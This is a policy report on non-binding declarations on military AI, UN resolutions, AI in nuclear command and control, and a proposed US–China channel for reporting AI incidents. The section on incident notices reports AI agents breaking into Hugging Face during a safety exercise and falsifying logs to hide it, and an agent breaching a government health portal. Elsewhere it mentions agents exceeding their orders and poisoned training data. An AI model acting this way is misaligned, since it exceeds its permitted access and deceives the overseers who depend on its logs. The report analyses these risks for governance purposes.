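Governments that want to pair a protocol on autonomous weapons with a non-binding declaration could build on existing texts. Since 2023, groups of states have issued four political declarations on military AI in general, and the UN General Assembly passed resolutions on it in 2024 and 2025. These texts cover uses that the treaty talks leave out, such as software that ranks targets for an officer to approve. The United States helped start this work but now opposes much of it.

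### How a non-binding text is supposed to work

Breaking a political declaration gives other states no legal claim, so supporters expect declarations to work by slowly changing what officials and officers regard as normal. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, explain this process with a model by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. First, a few governments promote a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave. Once enough important states accept it, others join more readily, a stage called a cascade. In the last stage, the norm becomes part of how armed forces ordinarily work and no longer needs promoting.

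A declaration can help at each stage. It gives officials shared terms. Without them, two governments may discuss "human oversight" for years and mean different things. A defence ministry with no AI policy can copy the text instead of writing its own, and richer states can train its lawyers and engineers. Once a government has made a public promise, allies, journalists and its own parliament can ask what it has done to keep that promise.

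Concern for its reputation will not always keep a state to its promise. Let *G* be what the state gains by breaking the promise, *q* the chance that others notice, and *R* the harm to its reputation if they do. The state has reason to keep its word only if *qR* is greater than *G*. Suppose *R* is 20 and *q* is 0.1, so that *qR* is 2. That might be enough to make an army train its operators properly, but not to make it give up a drone that wins battles. A more precise promise could raise *q* to 0.5 and *qR* to 10, because critics could then show that the state had broken it. (The numbers are invented.)

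Sweijs and Romansky think a norm spreads most easily when states can adopt it without harming their interests, check whether others comply and punish those who don't. The last two conditions are hard to meet for military AI, since armies keep their software secret and other states have few ways to punish a breach. Sweijs and Romansky also warn of "norm signalling", in which a government accepts a norm to improve its reputation or gain access to a discussion, and then carries on as before.

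### Four texts compared

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. The summit's *Call to Action* was general, and its main practical request was that governments write national strategies and principles for military AI. On the last day of the summit, the United States launched its own declaration. American officials wanted it to go into "far more granular detail", according to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026).

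The revised American text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, came out in November 2023 with ten measures. Under these, armed forces should review the legality of AI weapons, and senior officials should oversee "high-consequence" uses. Each system should have well-defined uses, and its developers should test it within them. Systems should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. As in the draft on autonomous weapons, the text uses "must" where international law already applies and "should" nearly everywhere else.

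These measures are more specific than the Hague text, but endorsers decide for themselves which uses are high-consequence and how much testing is enough. Critics cited by Sweijs and Romansky complain that neither text defines "responsible AI". Even specialists can misdescribe the declaration's legal status. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, uses "requires" and "mandates" to summarise the declaration, although it is not legally binding.

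South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in September 2024. The summit's *Blueprint for Action* lists 20 actions on international security, national practice and future governance. One was to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, this was the main reason China did not support the text.

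The February 2023 version of the American declaration had a sentence on nuclear weapons similar to the one in the Seoul text. The November version left it out, as did the text from the third summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, finds this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the United States accepted the sentence in Seoul.

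In other respects the A Coruña text, *Pathways to Action*, is the most practical of the four. REAIM participants wrote it to turn the earlier principles into procedures, and 21 of its 28 paragraphs are recommendations. Under these, armed forces would write testing requirements into their procurement rules, tie each system to the uses they have tested it for, keep records throughout its life, and have a way to report incidents. Each government would name an official, such as a chief responsible AI officer, to coordinate the work.

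The endorsers "invite" states, companies and others to follow all the recommendations "as applicable". The first recommendation is to comply with international law, so the endorsers are in effect inviting governments to do what the law already requires. The experts on autonomous weapons had the same difficulty with the word "should".

Under paragraph 12 of the A Coruña text, decision-support software should support human judgement and not replace it, with a degree of human involvement that suits the context, the task, and the operator's training and fatigue. Mentioning fatigue is sensible, because a tired officer approves more of what the machine suggests. But the paragraph sets no minimum time for checking a target and does not require the officer to see the evidence behind it, so an officer who approved a target every few seconds might still comply.

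The A Coruña text's paragraph on confidence-building measures is weaker. It covers exchanges of information on national policy, visits to research centres and arrangements for communicating in a crisis, but all of these are voluntary, and endorsers need only "consider" the last. Russia could evade the Vienna Document only by claiming that its exercise was below a threshold, whereas the A Coruña text has no threshold, so a government could do nothing and still comply.

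| Text | One of its most specific requests | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague *Call to Action* (February 2023) | Write a national strategy | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration (November 2023) | Be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways | 47 at first, later 53 | Wrote it, then stopped the process | No |
| Seoul *Blueprint for Action* (September 2024) | Keep humans in control of nuclear decisions | More than 60 | Yes | No |
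| A Coruña *Pathways to Action* (February 2026) | Keep records and report incidents | 45 | No | No |

### Why support fell

Of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit, 35 signed its declaration on the last day. RSIS counted 40 signatories by late February, and a later list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has 45. That is fewer than supported the Hague text, and the declaration was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China supported.

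The Spanish list includes states with much at stake, such as Britain, France, Pakistan, Turkey and Ukraine. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which recently left the landmine convention out of fear of Russia, are not on it. They may have stayed off the list for the same reason, although Finland also left the convention and is on the list.

Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies made governments hesitant to sign joint agreements, as Dawn reported. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* similarly argues that a government unsure of its relations with the great powers is reluctant to sign principles that those powers might oppose. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised the organisers, gave another reason: some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. If she is right,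 three years of work made the texts more precise and useful but reduced the number of governments willing to sign them.

China's reasons are less clear. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises a Chinese analyst, Jin, who thinks Beijing objects to vague terms such as "responsible use" and to rules that could lock in Western countries' lead. This is not an official explanation. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but China also declined the Seoul text over one of its clearest sentences.

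### Where the American declaration stands

The Political Declaration had a promising start. By November 2023 it had 47 endorsers (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*), including Britain, Japan, Singapore and Libya. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) called the text a blueprint for a growing consensus. Endorsers then held a plenary meeting and set up working groups.

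Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expected less from the process. In The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*, which puts the number of endorsers at 53, he described it as information sharing, not policymaking, and said the countries whose military AI should worry Americans most were absent. China, Russia, India and Brazil had not joined.

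The process, including the information sharing, stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security. Unlike Russia when it left the CFE Treaty, the United States did not have to give notice. It is unclear whether the Trump administration considers itself committed to the ten measures. In practice the declaration is dormant, and only their own statements hold the other endorsers to it.

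American policy has meanwhile moved in a different direction. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", as Just Security notes. The strategy's stated limit is "any lawful use", which omits most of what the declaration added to the law. In June President Trump replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security that, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

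### The General Assembly

After the Seoul summit, South Korea and the Netherlands took their work to the UN General Assembly. Resolution 79/239, passed in December 2024 with American support, asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on military AI and write a report. His report, published in 2025, recommended a dedicated process open to all states.

Resolution 80/58 of December 2025 took a much smaller step and called for three days of informal talks in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. China was not among the opponents or the states that abstained, although it declined the A Coruña text two months later. (A separate resolution passed that day, 80/23, concerns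 AI in nuclear command.)

The United States had therefore switched its vote from yes to no within a year. It explained that the resolution could lead towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology, as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This reads too much into a three-day meeting. Concern about what such meetings could lead to is more reasonable, because Just Security expected the talks to lead to a formal working group, and the General Assembly can adopt a treaty by majority vote. Such a treaty would still bind the United States only if it chose to join.

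American and Russian opposition also suggests that both governments think soft law has some effect, since they would otherwise have little reason to vote against these texts.

The talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes experts briefing delegates on systems such as Maven, which had helped American forces find targets in Iran a few months earlier. Many participants said that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement and increase the risk of escalation and civilian deaths. They discussed options including a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the participants agreed on little beyond continuing the talks.

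On 30 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a third resolution on military AI, with 171 states in favour, which provides for a "structured dialogue" on its responsible use (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). The full Assembly usually confirms such votes. The resolution would partly fill a gap that RSIS noticed in the A Coruña text, which did not take up a proposal from REAIM's own expert commission for a permanent dialogue.

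Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the Geneva talks could lead to a single forum for military AI and related issues, though they expect this to be difficult because many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant. The number of forums strains smaller foreign ministries. A diplomat who follows military AI may have to cover the expert talks on autonomous weapons, the General Assembly and the REAIM summits.

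The November 2026 Review Conference made the problem worse by not giving the experts on autonomous weapons a full mandate to negotiate. Just Security had predicted that without one, calls for a treaty through the General Assembly would grow loud, and states would probably not agree to a second formal process on military AI in general. In Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International accused states of putting the matter off for two more years. Those now pressing for a treaty in New York may have to compete with the structured dialogue for time and attention.

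### Whether declarations have changed national policy

There is no good public evidence that any of these texts has changed what an army buys or how it fights. RSIS and Just Security both review the summits, and neither names a government that altered a weapon, a doctrine or a contract because of them. Just Security describes the Seoul text as light on how to carry out its actions. Discussions of military AI in 2025 were still largely about terms and concerns, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026).

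Many endorsers had policies that resemble the declarations, but they had often adopted them first. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 that included auditable methods, testing within defined uses and the ability to switch systems off. The American declaration repeats these closely. NATO's members agreed a similar set in 2021, and Britain published its own policy in 2022. These governments could endorse the 2023 texts without changing much, which in Shaffer and Pollack's terms is compliance without effect.

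States outside the declarations have also written rules. India did not join the American declaration and is not on the A Coruña list, yet its defence ministry launched a framework for evaluating the trustworthiness of its armed forces' AI in October 2024. Counting the endorsers that have an AI policy would therefore be weak evidence that the declarations influence policy. A better test would be to look for a ministry that had no rule on a subject, endorsed a text containing one, and then adopted it in recognisable wording. Such cases are most likely in small and middle-sized states without large AI programmes, because they have the most to gain from copying.

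The United States is a harder test of whether concern for reputation keeps states committed, and the result is discouraging. It wrote one of the declarations and endorsed two others, then abandoned the process within two years of a change of government. Officials in other countries who had built their plans around American leadership were hurt most.

It is too early to call the effort a failure. Eighteen years passed between the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the covenants that made much of it binding. Armies also rarely explain why they rewrite a procedure, so any influence the texts have had on them may be hard to see. The texts have, however, had one visible effect on diplomacy. Military AI in general was not a separate item on the General Assembly's agenda until the REAIM hosts put it there in 2024.

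The 45 endorsers could make their progress over the next few years easier to judge by naming responsible officials and having REAIM publish the names. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a government keeps proper records of its AI systems, but they could at least see whether it has named an official. This may be the best time to propose this, because the A Coruña summit ended without a host for a fourth summit. RSIS argues that any future summit should work on carrying out existing documents instead of producing more.

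### Do declarations take the place of law?

Campaigners for a treaty suspect that declarations let governments look responsible while avoiding binding rules. American conduct on autonomous weapons supports this suspicion. Before the November 2026 conference, Washington proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted the work finished in one year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. Several generations of drones could be developed in five years. Turkey is another example. It endorsed the A Coruña text but resisted any step towards a binding instrument in the expert talks.

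Most of the other endorsers do not fit this suspicion. Four of the seven governments that formally proposed treaty negotiations before the conference, namely Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama, endorsed the A Coruña declaration. Doing so evidently did not weaken their support for a treaty. The main opponents of binding rules, the United States, Russia and Israel, mostly resisted non-binding ones too, at least in 2026. They did not endorse the A Coruña text and voted against resolution 80/58.

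Sweijs and Romansky describe an objection from some scholars that states should simply apply existing humanitarian and human rights law, and that new norms only draw attention away from it. They reply that this law certainly applies but does not settle how it applies to AI, and that the problem starts long before these systems are used in battle, with how firms build them and who buys them. The law on proportionality, for example, does not specify how a ministry should test software that estimates civilian harm.

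The best defence of the declarations is that, for many uses of military AI, there are no talks on binding rules for them to displace. The expert talks in Geneva cover only autonomous weapons. They don't cover a system like Maven, which leaves the decision to an officer, or a chatbot that helps write an intelligence report. A binding ban on AI in targeting came up at the June exchange, but nobody is negotiating one.

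The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 shows what non-binding rules could do. Had the US military followed the A Coruña recommendations, it would have limited the analyst's chatbot to uses it had tested, which might well not have included identifying a ship's cargo. It would also have kept records showing that AI had produced the finding, and officers could have checked those records before aircraft took off. The recommendation that software should support human judgement would have helped much less, since humans made the decision at every stage.

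The objection that declarations displace a treaty is strongest for autonomous weapons, where a draft of binding rules already exists and a weaker text could easily take its place. It is weak for decision support, because the realistic alternative for now is no international rule at all. Governments could reduce the risk by addressing autonomous weapons and decision support separately, and by stating in each declaration that it does not settle whether a treaty is needed. The A Coruña text partly does this by describing REAIM as a complement to other initiatives, but it only takes note of the treaty talks.

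## Nuclear decisions and crisis channels between the United States and China

China did not support the Seoul declaration of September 2024, which included a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons. Two months later, President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed on a narrower sentence on the same subject. The two countries have since added a dialogue on AI, a planned channel for reporting AI incidents and a spoken understanding about military decisions. These are all soft law, and they cover only a few of the ways in which AI could help start a nuclear war.

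### Where AI can enter nuclear command and control

AI could enter a nuclear command system through early warning, the fusion of intelligence, advice to leaders, or the launch itself.

Early warning relies on radars that track missiles in flight and satellites that detect the heat of their engines. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents, so a leader may have ten minutes or less to decide once officers have assessed the warning. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, argues that AI could reduce false alarms. It reproduces researcher Alice Saltini's comparison of American, Chinese and Russian sources, which all show interest in AI for early warning.

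False alarms have happened without AI. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong.

Even a very accurate warning system can mislead. Suppose, for illustration, that in a tense period the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. The system catches 99.9 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Over 10,000 such days, officers should expect about one real attack and about ten false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of alarms would be real. A leader told that the system is "99.9 per cent accurate" could easily believe that an alarm is probably real.

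If the false alarm rate fell to one day in 100,000, an alarm would be real about 91 per cent of the time. But nobody could confirm that rate from experience, because 100,000 days is 274 years. In a January 2026 commentary, RSIS points out that developers have little data with which to train or test AI for nuclear systems, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. A rival could also tamper with the training data so that the system ignores certain threats, and its owner might not notice until a crisis.

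Intelligence fusion means combining satellite images, intercepted messages and other reports into one picture of what a rival's forces are doing. This can weaken the safeguard of checking one kind of sensor against another. In the example above, if a radar with the same error rates independently reports an attack on the same day, the chance that the attack is real rises from 9 to 99 per cent. But if one AI model processes both signals and misreads them in the same way, the second report adds no evidence, although the officer on duty sees two confirmations. Fusion also brings in material from outside the nuclear system, such as the chatbot-assisted report about a Chinese ship that circulated in the US military in spring 2026.

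Decision advice includes software that lists a leader's options, estimates their results or recommends one. RSIS warns that such recommendations can look more objective than human judgement, so people under pressure may rely on them too much. Overreliance would matter more if the advice favoured escalation, as some language models' answers do in simulated crises.

At the launch stage, people or machines carry out the order. Governments have sometimes seen an advantage in automating part of this stage. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to send launch orders if a nuclear strike had cut off the leadership, although by most accounts a small crew still had to approve them. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike could be tempted to build an AI version.

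A promise to keep the launch decision under human control addresses this last danger but not the other three. A president could keep this promise and still rely on software to raise the alarm, assemble the evidence and rank the options.

The main commitments differ in how much of the chain they cover:

| Commitment | Early warning | Intelligence fusion | Decision advice | Decision to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
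| US–China statement (2024) | No | No | No | Yes |
| British and French policy | If critical to the decision | If critical to the decision | If critical to the decision | Yes |
| UN resolution 80/23 (2025) | Yes | Only within nuclear systems | Yes | Yes |
| Shenzhen understanding (2026), as a US official described it | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Almost certainly |

### The commitments from 2024 to 2026

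Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by War on the Rocks. The Seoul text had also covered actions that inform such a decision, which would include much of early warning. The Lima statement was narrower, which may be why China accepted it and not the Seoul text, though this is a guess. Lora Saalman, a researcher at SIPRI, wrote in February 2026 that the Lima statement was an important point of agreement, even as both countries showed signs of using AI more deeply in nuclear and related systems.

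Most other governments wanted more. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) covers whole systems for nuclear command, control and communications. In it, the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI will not start decisions to use the weapons. Despite the word "demands", the resolution is not binding.

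The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

According to RSIS, Russia said that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Pakistan thought the text overlooked risks outside command systems and differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems.

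The Western objection has some merit. The resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament and its verification, while better warning might prevent a war. However, a state can use AI for warning and still keep people in control, which is all the resolution requires. Britain and France had already promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. Their votes suggest they objected less to the principle than to letting the General Assembly set the terms.

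Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed the AI dialogue and a way for the two countries to notify each other of incidents. China's commerce ministry said the two men would lead the dialogue within their existing trade talks and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two presidents confirmed the arrangement at the end of the visit.

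The two governments used different terms for the subject of their dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents, and said the leaders had agreed to use "SI" instead of "AI", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

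This is harmless as long as both sides mean AI in general, as the Trump administration apparently does. But most specialists use "superintelligence" in a narrower sense. A future official who read the American text literally could decide that a fault in an ordinary targeting program was not a superintelligence incident and send no notice, while Chinese officials expected one.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

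If the understanding requires humans to take part in any military decision, a ship's automatic defences could break it each time they fired. If it requires a human only for launching a major operation, one general's order at the start of a war might satisfy it, whatever the machines did afterwards. Probably neither version would cover a single drone that chose its own target, like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia. Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions of minimum safeguards, according to the Czech iDNES.cz report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

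None of the written statements after the talks mentioned the understanding, according to the American state broadcaster VOA. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but the quoted remark does not mention military decisions. Trump announced "joint guardrails" without giving details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

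An unwritten promise can bind a state. In 1933 an international court held Norway to what its foreign minister had told a Danish diplomat about Greenland. But the court had a record of what was said and by whom. For Shenzhen, the public has only a treasury secretary's summary of a conversation between two presidents, which is a poor basis for a legal claim.

The two presidents also met Vladimir Putin that day. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI.

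The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was separate from the official AI dialogue, whose next round was due by the end of November. On 21 November the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. It is unclear whether that meeting took place, so it is safest to count only the September session.

### How crisis measures work

War on the Rocks describes the planned dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, since neither would limit AI or include enforcement. Such measures aim to stop rivals from misreading each other. The United States and the Soviet Union developed several after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when important messages between their leaders took hours to arrive.

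The first was the **hotline** of 1963. It began as a pair of teleprinters, partly because written messages give leaders time to translate accurately and think before they answer. During the 1967 war in the Middle East, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were for. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but not their purpose, which is the kind of information a crisis message can supply.

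The **Incidents at Sea Agreement** of 1972 dealt with conduct at a lower level, between ships and aircraft. American and Soviet ships had been shadowing each other closely, sometimes colliding, and aircraft had flown low over the other side's decks. The agreement requires ships to avoid collisions, to refrain from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's vessels, and to use agreed signals to show their intentions. Naval officers meet each year to review incidents, away from the publicity that would push diplomats to defend their own side.

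The agreement did not limit the size of either navy or provide for inspections. It worked fairly well because the other ship's captain could see a violation immediately, and neither navy wanted to lose a ship by accident. But it did not stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in 1988, in Black Sea waters where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, made communication between them routine. Staff in Washington and Moscow work around the clock and send each other notices in standard formats, for example before missile tests. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. Barack Obama used this link on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, according to War on the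 Rocks. The NotPetya attack followed eight months later, so the warning evidently did not end Russian cyber operations.

The link was more useful on 21 November 2024, when Russia fired a new medium-range missile, capable of carrying nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said that Russia had given notice through this channel shortly before the launch. Russia had suspended New START the year before, but it kept giving notice of missile launches, which reduced the danger to Russia itself.

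The 1972 and 1987 agreements were both formally binding, although they contained little that a court could enforce. Their drafters kept them narrow, and the US president could conclude them without Senate approval. In this field, trained staff and frequent use seem to have mattered more than whether an agreement was binding.

The weakest part of the American and Chinese record on crisis channels is their use. The two defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023 Chinese officials did not take American calls about a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. Charter 97's *U.S. And China To Open Military-to-military Communication Channels* (2025) reports that the two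 countries' defence chiefs agreed in November 2025 to open further military channels. These will not help much if the officials receiving the calls have no authority to answer.

### What an AI incident notice would need

The Trump–Xi channel is still mostly an intention. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. In 2026, about 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the break-in. That year, Australia also said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. If these agents had entered a Chinese military network, American officials would have needed to quickly explain something they did not yet understand.

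A defensive AI agent on an American military network could pursue an intruder into a Chinese server that also supports China's missile warning system. Chinese operators would then see an American program inside that system and have to decide whether it was the start of an attack.

**The trigger** is the kind of event that requires a side to consider sending a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to the other country's websites or networks, according to a second VOA report. This is a good trigger because engineers can identify it from what the program did, without first determining intent. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Notices are most useful for accidents, since a government that has ordered an attack would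 not want to announce it.

**The threshold** determines which of these events are serious enough for a notice. Let *m* be the chance that the other side sees the event and takes it for an attack, *L* the damage if that happens, *r* the share of this risk that a notice would remove, and *c* the harm from sending one, including embarrassment and exposed secrets. A notice is worthwhile when *mrL* exceeds *c*.

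With invented values of 0.02 for *m*, 0.5 for *r* and 1,000 for *L*, the benefit is 10. If *c* is 4, the government should send the notice. But if it has sent misleading notices before, *r* might fall to 0.1 and the benefit to 2, so the notice would no longer be worth sending.

In nuclear systems *L* is so large that a notice makes sense even when *m* is tiny. Each government could therefore immediately report any unauthorised AI activity inside the other's nuclear command or warning systems. Elsewhere, it could report only events that cause serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, an example given by Kyle Chan of Brookings. A low threshold for all systems would produce so many notices that duty officers might stop reading them carefully.

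**The sender** has to learn of the incident before it can report it. Triolo points out that each government first needs domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. A non-binding channel between states would therefore depend on binding duties at home, at least for private systems. In the example, the sender would be the US military, but trade officials lead the AI dialogue. China handles AI diplomacy partly through its foreign ministry's arms control department, while the United States has no single office for it. It would probably be most practical to link the new channel to a military duty centre and let its officers send a first notice without asking a minister, though this would be a large change, especially for China.

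**The content** of the first notice can be short:

- where the program is and when it got there, as far as the sender knows
- whether anyone ordered it to go there, or that this is still under investigation
- whether it is still running, and what the sender is doing to stop it
- how the other side can recognise and block it
- when the next message will follow

The fourth item does the most to make the notice believable. Any attacker can call an attack an accident, but it is much less likely to tell its victim how to shut the attack down. The sender should also avoid claiming too much, because an agent that falsifies its logs can mislead its own operators.

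The reply should come in two parts. Within minutes, the receiving officer should confirm that the notice has arrived, without accepting its explanation. A fuller answer can follow once engineers have compared the notice with their own records. If the two sides agree on this in advance, a duty officer in Beijing can acknowledge a message while the leadership is still deciding what to say. A fast acknowledgement also makes it easier to inform both countries' leaders quickly, which Sisson thinks should happen when an incident affects nuclear command.

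**Protecting secrets** is hard for both sides. The American notice would reveal something about how its defensive agents work, and the Chinese reply would reveal what China's sensors had detected. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods depends on how the two sides protect such information. A notice could describe effects without including code, model names or the reason the agent was there. Neither side should publish the other's notices or use them in prosecutions, or the next incident may go unreported. Secrecy also stands in the way of inspections, but a notice would reveal far less than an inspector could learn.

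The two governments could test much of this in an exercise with invented incidents, which would show whether anyone answers calls on the crisis channels. This would be a better use of the next dialogue round than another statement of principle.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

A week or two before the September summit, American and Chinese experts published more specific proposals. The experts belong to a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, and their work helps inform official talks, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

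Sisson proposes that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command and communications or on strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the attacked country could struggle to tell whether the attack was ordered. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries do not use the term for different levels of autonomy.

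These ideas fill a gap, since the 2024 statement covers decisions to use nuclear weapons but does not mention attacks on the other side's command systems. They would also make notices easier to interpret. If both sides had agreed that a human must order any such attack, an intrusion that nobody ordered would clearly be an accident that the side responsible should report.

Espionage is the main difficulty with a ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems. Both countries presumably want to know how the other's system works. Under such a ban, a defender could still mistake a program that is only copying files for one preparing to disable the system. A stronger rule would keep autonomous agents out of these systems for any purpose, including spying. Intelligence agencies would resist it, but they would keep their human-directed operations, and they too have reason to fear an agent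 that exceeds its orders inside a nuclear network.

### Whether unverifiable pledges are worth making

Sceptics can fairly object that outsiders cannot check whether a human really made a decision. A state could pledge human control and secretly automate its launch system, or keep an officer who approves whatever the computer recommends. A state that never wanted to automate launches could also keep the pledge without changing anything.

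Supporters reply that the pledge is meant to reduce fear, and that fear alone can make a state act dangerously. In the stag hunt, a state holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose China starts out 60 per cent sure that the United States will keep humans in charge of launches, and that any sincere American government would make the pledge. If an insincere one would certainly make it too, China learns nothing from the pledge and remains 60 per cent sure. If an insincere one would make it only half the time, the pledge makes China 75 per cent sure, which is enough for it to hold back.

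A pledge reassures only if a government with bad intentions might hesitate to make it. Vague pledges offer little reassurance because any government can accept them. Precise ones offer more, but Britain and France refused to support resolution 80/23 even though they had promised human control on their own. Refusing a pledge therefore does not show that a state plans to automate its nuclear launches, and accepting one is only modest evidence that it does not.

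The case for an incident channel is better because the recipient can check part of each message, such as whether a missile flies at the announced time or a rogue program stops when the sender says it will. After several accurate notices, the recipient has a reason to believe the next one. War on the Rocks adds that agreed expectations also make departures from them visible, as when Russia refused to answer questions under the Vienna Document before it invaded Ukraine.

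A vague understanding can also do harm. If Washington believes that Shenzhen ruled out large autonomous operations but Beijing does not, American officers who see a Chinese drone swarm in an exercise may take it for a broken promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to decide faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

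More ambitious agreements look unlikely soon. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent wants the dialogue to cover testing advanced models and ways to keep "human judgment firmly in command".

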